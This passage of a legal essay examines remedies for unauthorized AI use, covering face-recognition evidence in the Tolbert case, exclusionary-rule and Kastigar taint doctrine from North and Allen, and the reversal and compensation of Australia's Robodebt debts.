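In February 2025 the appeals court refused to require the judge to explain his ruling, as Mealey's reported in *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025). Seven months later it reversed the ruling because he had not explained it. Calabrese and her two colleagues found that he had never decided whether Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, or whether the affidavit would have shown probable cause without that statement. They sent the case back for those findings and expressed no view on whether a jury could hear about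 the gun. Some accounts misreport the decision, including Falaki's *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, which states that the appeals court allowed the evidence in and found probable cause without the face match.

The trial court then suppressed the evidence a second time, in a written order, and the State appealed again in case number 116018. The order is hard to find, but the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports Tolbert in the second appeal, cites one of the order's holdings, that a warrant application is a "court filing" of the kind that Clearview's disclaimer rules out. The outcome of the appeal is unclear, but Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 June 2026.

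### How taint reaches derived evidence

The exclusionary rule keeps evidence out of a criminal trial if police obtained it by violating the defendant's constitutional rights. The Supreme Court applied it to federal officers in 1914 and to state police in 1961, in *Mapp v. Ohio*. The Court now justifies the rule mainly as a deterrent, on the theory that police have less reason to break the law if they can't use what they find.

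A rule limited to the seized items would be easy to evade, as *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920) shows. Federal agents had taken a company's papers without authority. A court ordered them to return the originals, but the government had already photographed the papers, and it then used what it had learned to subpoena the originals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all". He added that the government could still prove the facts if it learned them from an independent source.

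The usual metaphor, "fruit of the poisonous tree", comes from *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a case about telephone taps that a federal statute prohibited. The Court required the defendant to prove the illegal tap first, and then gave him a chance to show that a substantial part of the case against him came from it. The government could respond that its evidence came from another source, or that the connection to the tap had become too weak to matter.

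The Court made that distinction most clearly in *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963). Drug agents broke into James Toy's home without good grounds and questioned him in his bedroom. Toy named Johnny Yee, who handed over heroin. The Court excluded Toy's words and the heroin from the case against Toy. But it allowed a statement from Wong Sun, whom agents had also arrested unlawfully, because he had gone home and voluntarily returned days later to make it.

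Wong Sun would never have made his statement without the unlawful arrest, but the Court said that was not enough to exclude the statement. The test is whether police got the evidence by exploiting the illegality or by means distinct enough to remove the taint. That is much narrower than the FTC's "in whole or in part" standard.

The alleged wrong in Tolbert's case is misleading the judge who issued the warrant, and the pistol is its direct result. If police found a witness through one of the seized phones, the witness's testimony would be one step further removed from that wrong, and a court would have to apply *Wong Sun*.

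Much unauthorized AI use falls outside the rule because breaking a software company's terms or a police department's own policy doesn't violate the Constitution. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the Supreme Court declined to exclude evidence from an arrest that broke only state law. Falaki would close part of this gap by treating every police face search as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and arrests, so police would need a warrant to run one.

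The Fourth Amendment also limits only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Court let prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen. Fan (2025) describes the case of Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., whom a company's face-recognition program wrongly matched to an armed robber. If a shop unlawfully ran such a search on its own initiative and gave police the name, the exclusionary rule would usually not apply.

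### When derived evidence comes in anyway

Courts can admit derived evidence if prosecutors show that they also obtained it lawfully. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse and saw bales of marijuana. They left, applied for a warrant without mentioning the break-in, and returned to seize 270 bales. The Supreme Court held that the bales were admissible if the agents would have sought the warrant anyway and nothing they had seen inside influenced the judge who issued it. The Court sent the case back for a finding on whether the agents would have sought the warrant anyway, much as the Ohio court sent back Tolbert's case.

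This exception has already allowed a prosecution involving facial recognition to continue. The ACLU's brief includes a 2024 Minnesota order in *State v. Archambault*, a case about a television stolen from a clinic. An analyst had run a suspect's picture through a face-recognition program, picked Gerald Archambault out of 20 booking photos, and failed to keep the results. The judge found the process too unreliable and suppressed the match, but refused to dismiss the charge because police had also received an independent tip naming Archambault.

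Under inevitable discovery, courts can admit evidence that police would have found lawfully, even if they never did. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective improperly got a murder suspect to lead him to a child's body while some 200 volunteers were searching nearby. The Court admitted the evidence because the volunteers would have found the body. Prosecutors have to show this on the balance of probabilities. In Tolbert's case, they could point out that detectives were already watching the building and might have stopped the man on the street and asked his name. The difficulty is that courts require proof that police would have done so.

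Sometimes evidence comes from the illegality, but the connection is too weak to justify excluding it, which lawyers call attenuation. Under *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), courts mainly consider how much time passed, what happened in between, and how deliberate or flagrant the misconduct was. Richard Brown confessed within two hours of an unlawful arrest, and the Court held that reading him his rights had not by itself broken the connection.

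*Utah v. Strieff* (2016) is more worrying for anyone concerned about face searches. An officer stopped Edward Strieff without adequate grounds, checked his name, and found an outstanding warrant for a traffic offence. He arrested and searched Strieff and found methamphetamine, all within minutes. The Court admitted the drugs because the warrant was valid, predated the stop, and had nothing to do with it. A face search also gives police a stranger's name, which they can check for warrants. Even if courts held some face searches unconstitutional, *Strieff* might let police keep whatever they found on people who turned out to have outstanding warrants.

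Good faith is the last of these limits. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court allowed evidence from a search because officers had reasonably relied on a warrant, even though it later proved to lack probable cause. *Herring v. United States* (2009) applied similar reasoning to an arrest based on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier but left in its database. The error was negligent and isolated, so excluding the drugs and gun that police found would have deterred little. By the same reasoning, a hidden fault in face-recognition software would probably not lead to exclusion unless police had reason to know about it.

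*Leon* doesn't apply when an officer misled the judge, which gives police a good reason to be open with judges. If Legg had disclosed the Clearview search and a judge had signed the warrant anyway, the gun would probably be admissible even if a later court thought the evidence was too weak to support the warrant.

### Striking paragraph 20

A judge may issue a search warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in the place police want to search. *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) lets a defendant challenge the truth of the officer's affidavit for the warrant. He has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the false material. If the rest doesn't show probable cause, the court voids the warrant and excludes what police found. An omission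 counts as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead or recklessly ignored whether it would.

Ohio has a second test, from *State v. Castagnola* (2015), for officers who present an inference as a fact. In that case, a detective inferred that a suspect had looked up an address on his computer and didn't tell the judge it was an inference. A court first asks whether the hidden inference was significant, based on its relevance to the warrant and the complexity of the reasoning behind it. The outcome then depends on the officer's state of mind.

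| What the court finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A knowingly or recklessly false statement (*Franks*) | Removes the statement and reassesses the rest |
| A significant inference, hidden deliberately or with conscious indifference (*Castagnola*) | Suppresses the evidence without reassessing the rest |
| A significant inference, hidden through negligence (*Castagnola*) | Removes the inference, adds the omitted facts and reassesses |

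The State denies that the affidavit contained any false statement, misleading omission or improper inference. Legg testified that detectives had compared the shop stills with other pictures of Tolbert to confirm the match for themselves.

The ACLU replies that the fusion center never provided an identification. Its email called Tolbert a "likely match" and referred to similar facial features. The brief compares this to *Pinkney v. Meadville*, where an officer swore that a witness had "recognized" a suspect, though the witness had said only that the suspect looked "an awful lot like" the attacker. A federal court found the officer's statement misleading. The ACLU also cites research in which people choosing from a software-generated list of faces made errors about half the time. This weakens the detectives' comparison, since the software had selected Tolbert because he resembled the man in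 the shop.

"Received an identification" does seem hard to defend as a description of that email. Whether Legg was reckless is a closer question. Under Ohio law, recklessness requires that he had serious doubts about what he wrote, and he may have had none once the name led to an address in the building he was already watching. But he admitted receiving a disclaimer about how far to trust the result.

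Clearview's ban on using the results in court filings seems less important, although the trial court relied on it. Judges regularly issue warrants based on hearsay that would be inadmissible at trial, and a software company's terms can't limit what a judge may consider. The ACLU says its argument doesn't depend on the ban.

If the court does remove paragraph 20, the affidavit still describes the shooting, the gunman running towards number 403, and a man who matched his appearance coming from that area six days later. In paragraph 21, Legg adds that police saw this man leave and re-enter the building by the front door. The State argues that this is enough because the front door opens only into Apartment 1, and that paragraph 20 therefore had "no bearing on probable cause".

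But Legg didn't say where the door led. He described the building as a three-storey dwelling with multiple units, and the police report that explains the door is dated 21 February, the day after the judge signed the warrant. A court applying *Franks* can't add facts the first judge never had. Without paragraph 20, the affidavit arguably justifies searching the building but gives no reason to pick Apartment 1. Tolbert has the slightly better argument here. The search might have been upheld if Legg had added one more sentence about the door, which would have had nothing to do with AI.

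The result could change if the court corrected paragraph 20 instead of removing it, as it would under the last row of the table. Legg would then have written that a face search returned eight photos, two of them of a parolee whose address was Apartment 1 in the building under surveillance. That coincidence is quite strong evidence. Suppose all the results were wrong and showed seven different people scattered at random among Cleveland's roughly 360,000 residents, and that 20 people live in the building. The chance that at least one of the seven lives there is about

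7 × 20 ÷ 360,000 ≈ 0.0004

or one in 2,600. False matches aren't really random, since relatives look alike and may live together, and Tolbert disputes that the state database listed him at that apartment. The figure also says nothing about whether the man in the shop was the gunman. Even so, I think most judges would have signed the honest version.

Removing the paragraph approximates what would have happened if police had never run the face search, while correcting it shows what would have happened if they had run it and told the truth. Correcting it seems to better measure the harm the omission did, but it deters less, because an officer who hides a search loses nothing if disclosing it would not have changed the outcome.

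### What exclusion leaves in place

A suppression order stops prosecutors from using the evidence to prove Tolbert's guilt at trial, but it doesn't erase anything. If he wins the second appeal, police will still have the pistol, and the detectives will still know what they found. The fusion center may still have its report, and Clearview can keep pictures of his face in its database.

Suppression doesn't prevent every official use of evidence. Prosecutors may use suppressed evidence to contradict a defendant who testifies, and a grand jury may consider it when deciding whether to bring charges. The Supreme Court has also refused to require exclusion in deportation hearings and, in *Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole v. Scott* (1998), at hearings on whether to return a parolee to prison. The evidence in *Scott* was guns found in an unlawful search of a parolee's home, so an Ohio parole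 board could probably consider the pistol in Tolbert's case even if a jury never hears about it.

Exclusion is much easier to carry out than deletion because a judge controls what the jury hears. She can enforce it without finding every copy of the report or changing what anyone remembers. Enforcement gets harder when prosecutors offer new evidence and have to show that the suppressed material didn't lead them to it, and harder still when they have to prove that a witness wasn't influenced.

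A defendant also has to learn about the AI use before he can challenge it. Tolbert's prosecutors disclosed the face search after his arrest. A Washington Post review of records from more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states, cited by the ACLU, found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about such searches. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* reports that the fusion center ran 975 face searches for 158 police agencies in nearly six months. Officials refused to name the agencies. When the station asked Cleveland's public safety director, he or she said the city wasn't using facial recognition at the time.

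### Suing over a false match

Excluding evidence is of little use to someone whom police arrest by mistake and prosecutors never put on trial. She has already lost time, and perhaps her job, and her main remedy is to sue for damages.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and he spent time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year, when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), his complaint alleges that Detective Ryan Kilmer relied on a face match alone, although department policy treats matches only as leads.

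On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, *Osorio v. Kilmer*. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also declined, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer had no other evidence.

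A small amount of corroboration can defeat such a claim. In August 2025 Judith Levy, a federal judge in Michigan, dismissed a suit over the carjacking arrest of a woman named Woodruff. Michigan Public (2025) reports that police had put Woodruff's photo in a lineup after a facial recognition search, and the victim picked her out. Levy found the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause. According to the ACLU's brief, Levy also wrote that such searches "may be fundamentally unreliable".

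This kind of corroboration isn't independent of the software. A face search finds people who look like the person in the video, so an honest witness may well pick the same wrong person. To be independent, the second piece of evidence should concern something other than her face, such as where she was that day.

Angela Lipps says police ignored that kind of evidence. *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* (Agraz, 2026) reports that a face search made her a suspect in bank thefts in North Dakota, though she says she had never been there. Her lawsuit, filed on 15 September 2026, seeks $10 million from the city of Fargo and a detective, and alleges that they had evidence placing her in Tennessee at the time. If she wins, the damages will reflect a judgment about what nearly six months in jail are worth. The ACLU counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests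 in the United States caused by police relying on a false face match.

### European regulators and courts

European data protection authorities can act against a face search without waiting for a criminal trial. In May 2023 Austria's authority found that Clearview had unlawfully processed one complainant's face data and ordered the company to erase it. That decision concerned Clearview's own database, but Sweden's authority had already acted against police use. In February 2021 it fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. It also told them to inform the people whose data they had sent to the company, where secrecy rules allowed, and to get that data erased as far as possible. These measures address copies of the data and notice to the people affected, which an American suppression order does not, but they don't settle whether a criminal court may use what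 the search revealed.

Courts may often use unlawfully obtained evidence. The European Court of Human Rights leaves admissibility mainly to national law and asks whether the trial as a whole was fair. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), police had secretly recorded a man discussing a heroin deal, and the recording was practically the only evidence against him. The court found that the recording violated his right to privacy but that using it to convict him did not make the trial unfair. It is much stricter about evidence obtained by torture. National rules vary. An English judge may exclude evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair, while German courts usually weigh the seriousness of the breach against the interest in solving the crime.

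The European Court of Human Rights has also ruled on facial recognition. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police had used it to identify and find a man who staged a peaceful one-person protest on the metro. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

EU law adds a narrower rule that could matter more for AI evidence. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that French police had infiltrated. It held that national courts must disregard certain evidence if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to weigh heavily in the findings of fact. A face match could fall under this rule if it were central to the case and the prosecution refused to disclose the software's error rates or the other faces it had returned.

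## United States v. North and people who have already seen forbidden material

Forbidden information is harder to keep out of a trial than a pistol, because a court can't make a witness forget what he has heard. American judges have dealt with this problem mainly in cases about compelled testimony, where the law is stricter than the exclusionary rule and has no exception for officers who acted in good faith.

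The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence that could help convict them of a crime. The government can override a refusal by granting immunity. The witnesses in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) wanted immunity from any prosecution over the matters they discussed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government may still prosecute, but it can't use the testimony or anything derived from it, even as a lead.

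The witnesses objected that nobody could detect the subtler uses, such as a prosecutor picking up a name. The Court responded by putting the burden of proof on the prosecution. Once a defendant shows that he testified under immunity, prosecutors must prove that all the evidence they use comes from sources "wholly independent" of what he said. They only have to prove this on the balance of probabilities, but the defendant doesn't have to rely on their good faith.

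### Six days of televised testimony

In November 1986 a Lebanese newspaper revealed that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Some of the proceeds had gone to rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had outlawed such help. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, had run much of the operation. Congress gave him immunity and made him testify for six days in July 1987, live on national television and radio.

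Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating the same events, had warned Congress that this might make a prosecution impossible. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, part of his final report, describes how his office prepared. Before North testified, the office recorded what potential witnesses knew, which the lawyers called "canning" their statements. It also kept its staff away from the broadcasts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Immunity Argument Filed*, one lawyer on the team studied the testimony under orders not to tell his colleagues what was in it.

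Prosecutors told the grand jury to avoid the coverage and told witnesses to answer only from their own knowledge. At the trial, Judge Gerhard Gesell excused every potential juror who remembered any of North's testimony. The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North* recounts that Gesell also turned away a witness who said he couldn't follow the instruction to leave that testimony out of his answers. In May 1989 the jury acquitted North on nine counts and convicted him on three: helping to obstruct Congress, destroying official documents, and accepting a home security system as an illegal gift.

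In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set aside North's convictions by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the prosecutors had avoided significant exposure to North's testimony, but it was concerned about the witnesses, many of whom it described as "thoroughly soaked" in it.

Officials at the Justice Department, the CIA and the White House had watched North's testimony, and some had collected transcripts and written summaries to prepare their superiors and colleagues to testify. One CIA lawyer videotaped most of the testimony and made notes on the transcripts. Robert McFarlane, North's former boss and a key prosecution witness, had testified to Congress before North. He asked to testify again after North, and when he did, he revised his account and remembered things he had not mentioned the first time.

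Gesell had reasoned that jogging a witness's memory was not a "use" of North's testimony as long as the witness told the truth. The majority rejected this with a hypothetical in which a man has completely forgotten some events, then remembers them after listening from the gallery as the defendant testifies about them under immunity. If prosecutors call the man as a witness, they are using the defendant's own words against him, even if the recovered memory is accurate.

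The majority also didn't think warnings could solve the problem, because a witness can't work out for every answer what he would have known without the broadcast. Gesell had read the grand jury transcripts, but he couldn't tell from them whether a witness remembered a detail or got it from the broadcast unless the witness said so.

The court sent the case back for an inquiry into each witness's evidence, line by line if necessary. Prosecutors could clear a witness by showing that he had never been exposed to North's testimony, or that they had recorded all of his evidence before he was exposed to it. Unless the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, North would get a new trial if prosecutors had used tainted evidence at trial, and Gesell would have to dismiss the charges if they had used it before the grand jury.

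### The dissent and the end of the case

Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented. She found it striking that North's lawyers could not point to any tainted testimony. When the D.C. Circuit largely refused a rehearing in November 1990, she summed up the majority's rule as "either can the witness or can his testimony". She called this unworkable because one witness's statements often raise new questions for earlier witnesses, so prosecutors can't record everything in advance. She also warned that officials could protect a colleague from prosecution just by watching his testimony.

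The majority replied that recording was only one way to meet the burden of proof, and that prosecutors who suspected a witness of sabotage could record his account first. It also refused to make North produce examples. That seems right, since a defendant usually can't find out what a witness would have said without the broadcast. A witness who honestly couldn't tell how far he had been influenced would be a problem for the prosecution, because the burden was on it.

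McFarlane was that witness. At the new hearing in September 1991, he said North's "riveting" testimony had "colored" his own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Influenced by North, McFarlane Testifies*. He insisted that the facts he gave at trial came from his own knowledge and from documents, and he could not name any statement that North's testimony had changed. This would have done little for North if he had carried the burden of proof, but the burden was on the prosecution. Walsh asked to drop the case, and Gesell dismissed the charges on 16 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charges Against North Dismissed* (1991).

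The related case against John Poindexter makes Wald's worry about sabotage look better founded. Poindexter, another of North's former bosses, had also testified to Congress under immunity. Prosecutors called North as a witness, but he said he could no longer tell what he had experienced himself from what he had heard Poindexter say. The trial judge concluded that North was lying to help Poindexter and let him testify. In *United States v. Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit reversed all five convictions. It held that disbelieving North did not prove that his memory was unaffected by Poindexter's testimony. The dissenting judge, Abner Mikva, complained that future defendants would need only "a well timed case of amnesia".

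### The annotated transcripts in Allen

A prosecution can also fail even if a witness denies any influence. In the Second Circuit case *United States v. Allen* (2017), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had compelled two London bankers, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to testify about manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate they had helped set for the Dutch bank Rabobank. US prosecutors were investigating too, so the two governments agreed to keep their investigations separate, and the Americans interviewed each witness before the British did.

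The separation failed because of a routine disclosure. The British authority opened a case against a colleague, Paul Robson, and sent him the evidence, including Allen's and Conti's testimony. Robson underlined and annotated it and took about five pages of notes. The British authority then dropped its case, and American prosecutors charged him. He pleaded guilty and became a key witness. He was the only source for the claim that Allen had told staff to adjust the bank's LIBOR figures to suit its traders.

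The trial judge accepted Robson's assurance that the transcripts had not affected his evidence, partly because other evidence supported it. The appeals court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors had to prove that the transcripts did not "shape, alter, or affect" what Robson told them, and the best proof would have been an earlier statement that matched. But when the British interviewed Robson, before he read the transcripts, he denied any wrongdoing at the bank. The court reversed the convictions and dismissed the charges.

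Prosecutors can still win these disputes. In the LIBOR case *Connolly*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that testimony compelled by the same British authority had not tainted the evidence given to the grand jury. *United States v. Connolly* (2019) mentions that finding, which a defendant was asking the court to reconsider.

### Replacing the people who know

Courts can avoid some of these inquiries into memory by having different people do the work. In *United States v. Hinton*, which the D.C. Circuit discussed in *North*, a woman gave some 200 pages of immunized testimony to a grand jury that later indicted her. An appeals court reversed her conviction because it considered examining the jurors' minds "both impractical and unpalatable". It required a different grand jury instead. The judges in *North* declined to make this automatic and preferred to let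 prosecutors try to prove that nobody had used the testimony.

Courts disagree about whether the same logic applies to prosecutors. In *United States v. McDaniel*, a prosecutor read three volumes of the defendant's testimony without knowing that the defendant had immunity. The appeals court did not believe the prosecutor could have disregarded it, and ruled for the defendant. Other courts have refused to stop a case merely because such testimony may have slightly influenced a prosecutor's thinking. They point out that a stricter rule would give the witness the complete immunity that *Kastigar* held was unnecessary.

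The prosecution of Blackwater security guards who shot civilians in Baghdad in 2007 shows that replacing people who have seen forbidden material can take several attempts. State Department investigators had compelled the guards to give statements, which reached the press. The D.C. Circuit (2011) recounts that the main grand jury witnesses admitted reading the news reports, so prosecutors took an edited version of the case to a second grand jury. The trial judge still found too much taint and dismissed the charges. The appeals court told him to reconsider the evidence piece by piece, and the government then brought in new prosecutors and another grand jury. A trial jury convicted four guards in 2014.

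### Privileged documents sent by mistake

Lawyers in civil cases face a milder version of the problem when an opponent accidentally sends them a privileged document, such as a client's confidential letter to her lawyer. Meagher & Geer (2018), a law firm, explains that under the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, a lawyer who realises the document was sent by mistake must promptly notify the sender. If the sender claims it back, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B), in force since December 2006, requires the recipient to promptly return, sequester or destroy the document and any copies. The recipient must also try to retrieve it from anyone else who received it, and can't use it until the court has ruled on the claim.

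Sequestering a document means locking it away, which preserves it in case the claim of privilege fails. In *Klein v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the plaintiffs wanted to sequester disputed documents so that they could challenge the claim, while Facebook wanted them returned or destroyed. Sequestering can still be strict. Sidley, another law firm, describes a 2024 ruling in Mississippi that forbade the recipient even to look at the documents before the court decided. The sender must also keep the original, so the evidence needed to settle the dispute survives.

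None of this makes the lawyer forget what she read. Courts usually take no further action if she stopped after the first page, but they may disqualify her from the case if she studied the document and used it. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), a lawyer had obtained his opponent's notes of a meeting with expert witnesses, studied them, and given copies to his own experts. California's Supreme Court upheld the disqualification of his side's lawyers and experts. Their clients had to start again with new ones, which is a heavy burden if the clients did nothing wrong.

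Prosecutors who seize a lawyer's files often try to prevent exposure with a filter team, a separate group of agents and lawyers who read everything first and pass on only what isn't privileged. The weakness is that the filter team works for the same government as the prosecutors. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped such a team from reviewing files seized from a Baltimore law firm, most of which concerned clients who had nothing to do with the investigation. The court wanted a judge to oversee the sorting instead.

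### Telling people to ignore what they know

Telling people to disregard what they have seen would be much easier, and psychologists have tested how well this works. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* and found that inadmissible evidence still affected verdicts after a judge told jurors to ignore it.

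Professional training only sometimes helps people ignore what they have seen. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave judges hypothetical cases. Judges who ruled that a damaging lawyer-client conversation was privileged were still influenced by it when they decided the case. Judges did better at ignoring a confession that police had obtained by violating a suspect's right to a lawyer.

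The reason for the exclusion also matters. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, Kassin and Sommers (1997) had mock jurors consider a murder case that included an incriminating wiretap. The jurors largely ignored the recording when the judge excluded it because it was hard to hear, but it still made them more likely to convict when the judge excluded it because police had obtained it illegally. People seem much less willing to discard information they think is true but improperly obtained than information they think is wrong.

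These findings are discouraging for undoing the effects of unauthorized AI use, because the objection is often to the lack of permission rather than the quality of the answer. A caseworker who thinks the model was right will probably still be influenced by its answer after her manager tells her to ignore it. But the experiments were short, used invented cases, and did not involve AI.

### A caseworker who has read the model's answer

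No court appears to have applied *Kastigar* to an official who read an unauthorized AI output, so what follows is an inference from these cases. Courts would probably not impose the rule on their own, because its strictness comes from the right against self-incrimination. A benefits office that breaks its own AI policy has not violated that right. But a regulator or the office itself could adopt the same approach.

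In the benefits-office example, a model recommended cutting a claimant's payment from $900 to $600, and her caseworker made the cut. Under a *Kastigar* rule, the office could defend a cut only by proving that it had a basis other than the model. The caseworker's assurance that she would have decided the same way without the model would be weak evidence, like Robson's. If she had written a dated note before opening the model's answer, recording the claimant's part-time work and proposing a payment of $800, the note would be good evidence for a cut to $800, but not to $600.

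Without such a note, the office would lose and have to restore the full $900. Over the six months it would owe the claimant $1,800, though $1,300 would put her where she would have been without the model. The extra $500 comes from putting the burden of proof on the office. That seems fair, since the office broke the rule and only it could have kept the record. But the money would come from public funds, and the total could be substantial across 40 households.

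The alternative is to give the file to a caseworker who has never seen the model's answer. Her decision is also an estimate of what the office would have paid without the model, which the burden of proof does not provide. It is only an estimate, since two careful caseworkers can disagree about the same file.

Someone who will not decide the case first has to remove the model's answer and anything else that reveals its recommendation, including the current payment of $600 and any later notes or emails that mention the recommendation. The new caseworker should see the file as it stood before the office used the model, plus any facts that came later from other sources.

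If each fresh review takes two hours, reviewing the 40 cuts would take 80 hours, or about two weeks for one person. Reviewing all 1,000 files would take that person about a year. The office could reasonably start with the cuts and then check a random sample of the other 960 files for underpayments.

Replacing the caseworker gets harder as more people see the model's answer. Officials at the housing department and the tax authority, who received the results, may be no more independent than the caseworker. In a small office, everyone may have seen the spreadsheet, so outside reviewers would have to do the work. Notifying claimants can cause the same problem, as the routine disclosure to Robson did. A claimant who receives her full file may quote the model's figure in her appeal, where the new caseworker will read it. She should still get the file, but whoever cleans the file should also check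 the appeal papers.

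## Robodebt and the reversal of automated decisions

A *Kastigar* rule requires an office that breaks the rules to prove that its decisions had some other basis. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, without any legal basis, and left them to prove that they owed nothing. The government has been reversing the results since 2020.

Robodebt was a rule-based system that applied a fixed formula anyone could check with a calculator. Because it didn't use machine learning, it had no weights that might retain somebody's data. The government also had records of the debts and enough money to refund them. These decisions should have been about as easy to reverse as automated decisions ever are.

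### The averaging error

Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, dates the first Robodebt pilot to early 2015. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, describes how the scheme worked from about July 2015 to November 2019. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what she had reported to the agency each fortnight. If the two differed, she had to explain why. If she didn't explain it well enough, the agency decided that she owed a debt, which it could take from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

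Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, so her average income is

13 × A$1,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

She now appears to have hidden A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), her supposed overpayment is

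13 × 0.5 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$2,600

In fact she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and people who need benefits for part of a year usually don't have one.

The law required the agency to use actual fortnightly income. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later established that government lawyers had raised this problem in late 2014. In passages Beach quotes, the commission recounts that ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that they would need to change the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet stated that no change was needed and didn't mention averaging. A tribunal that reviews welfare decisions then rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued.

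### Cancelling the debts

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and a class action began the same month. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Conversation reports that in the November 2020 settlement the government agreed to repay the A$751 million with A$112 million in interest.

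The interest was small. The A$112 million comes to less than A$300 for each person who had paid, and the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that this sum included legal costs. People who had received a demand but paid nothing got no share. The government also promised not to pursue the invalid debts and accepted court declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made.

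Cancelling debts based on how they were calculated spared people from having to prove that their own debt was wrong. Some of them had probably been overpaid, so the rule would have forgiven a few genuine debts. The alternative was to estimate what each person would have owed if the method had not been used. At two hours a file, the pace assumed for the benefits office, one worker would have needed more than 400 years to review every case.

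### Compensation for people who registered

The 2020 settlement might have ended the matter if the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had not made thousands of documents public, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action. The documents supported a new legal claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it, and had a similar state of mind about the harm. The Commission's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations.

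Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the first settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to a second settlement. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced it in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, where she called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government.

Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million to administer the payments and A$13.5 million in legal costs. A company that helped fund the litigation will receive A$35 million of the compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the rest of the compensation averages about A$3,500 each.

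People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, without submitting any evidence, if the government took more from them than they owed. People who paid nothing, or no more than they owed, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which takes longer but can include lost income, up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, and uncapped damages for especially bad treatment. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

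The settlement gives nothing to people who answered a Robodebt letter with their real income figures. Their debts stand because the agency calculated them from those figures. The agency might never have found some of these debts without the scheme, so an order as broad as the FTC's "in whole or in part" could have cancelled them too.

The government identified the people affected from its own records. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the agency sent them notices in November 2025 by mail, email, text message or its online inbox. But the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who didn't register by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to claim compensation. Beach later admitted people who had registered by 15 May and readmitted 531 who had left the class action.

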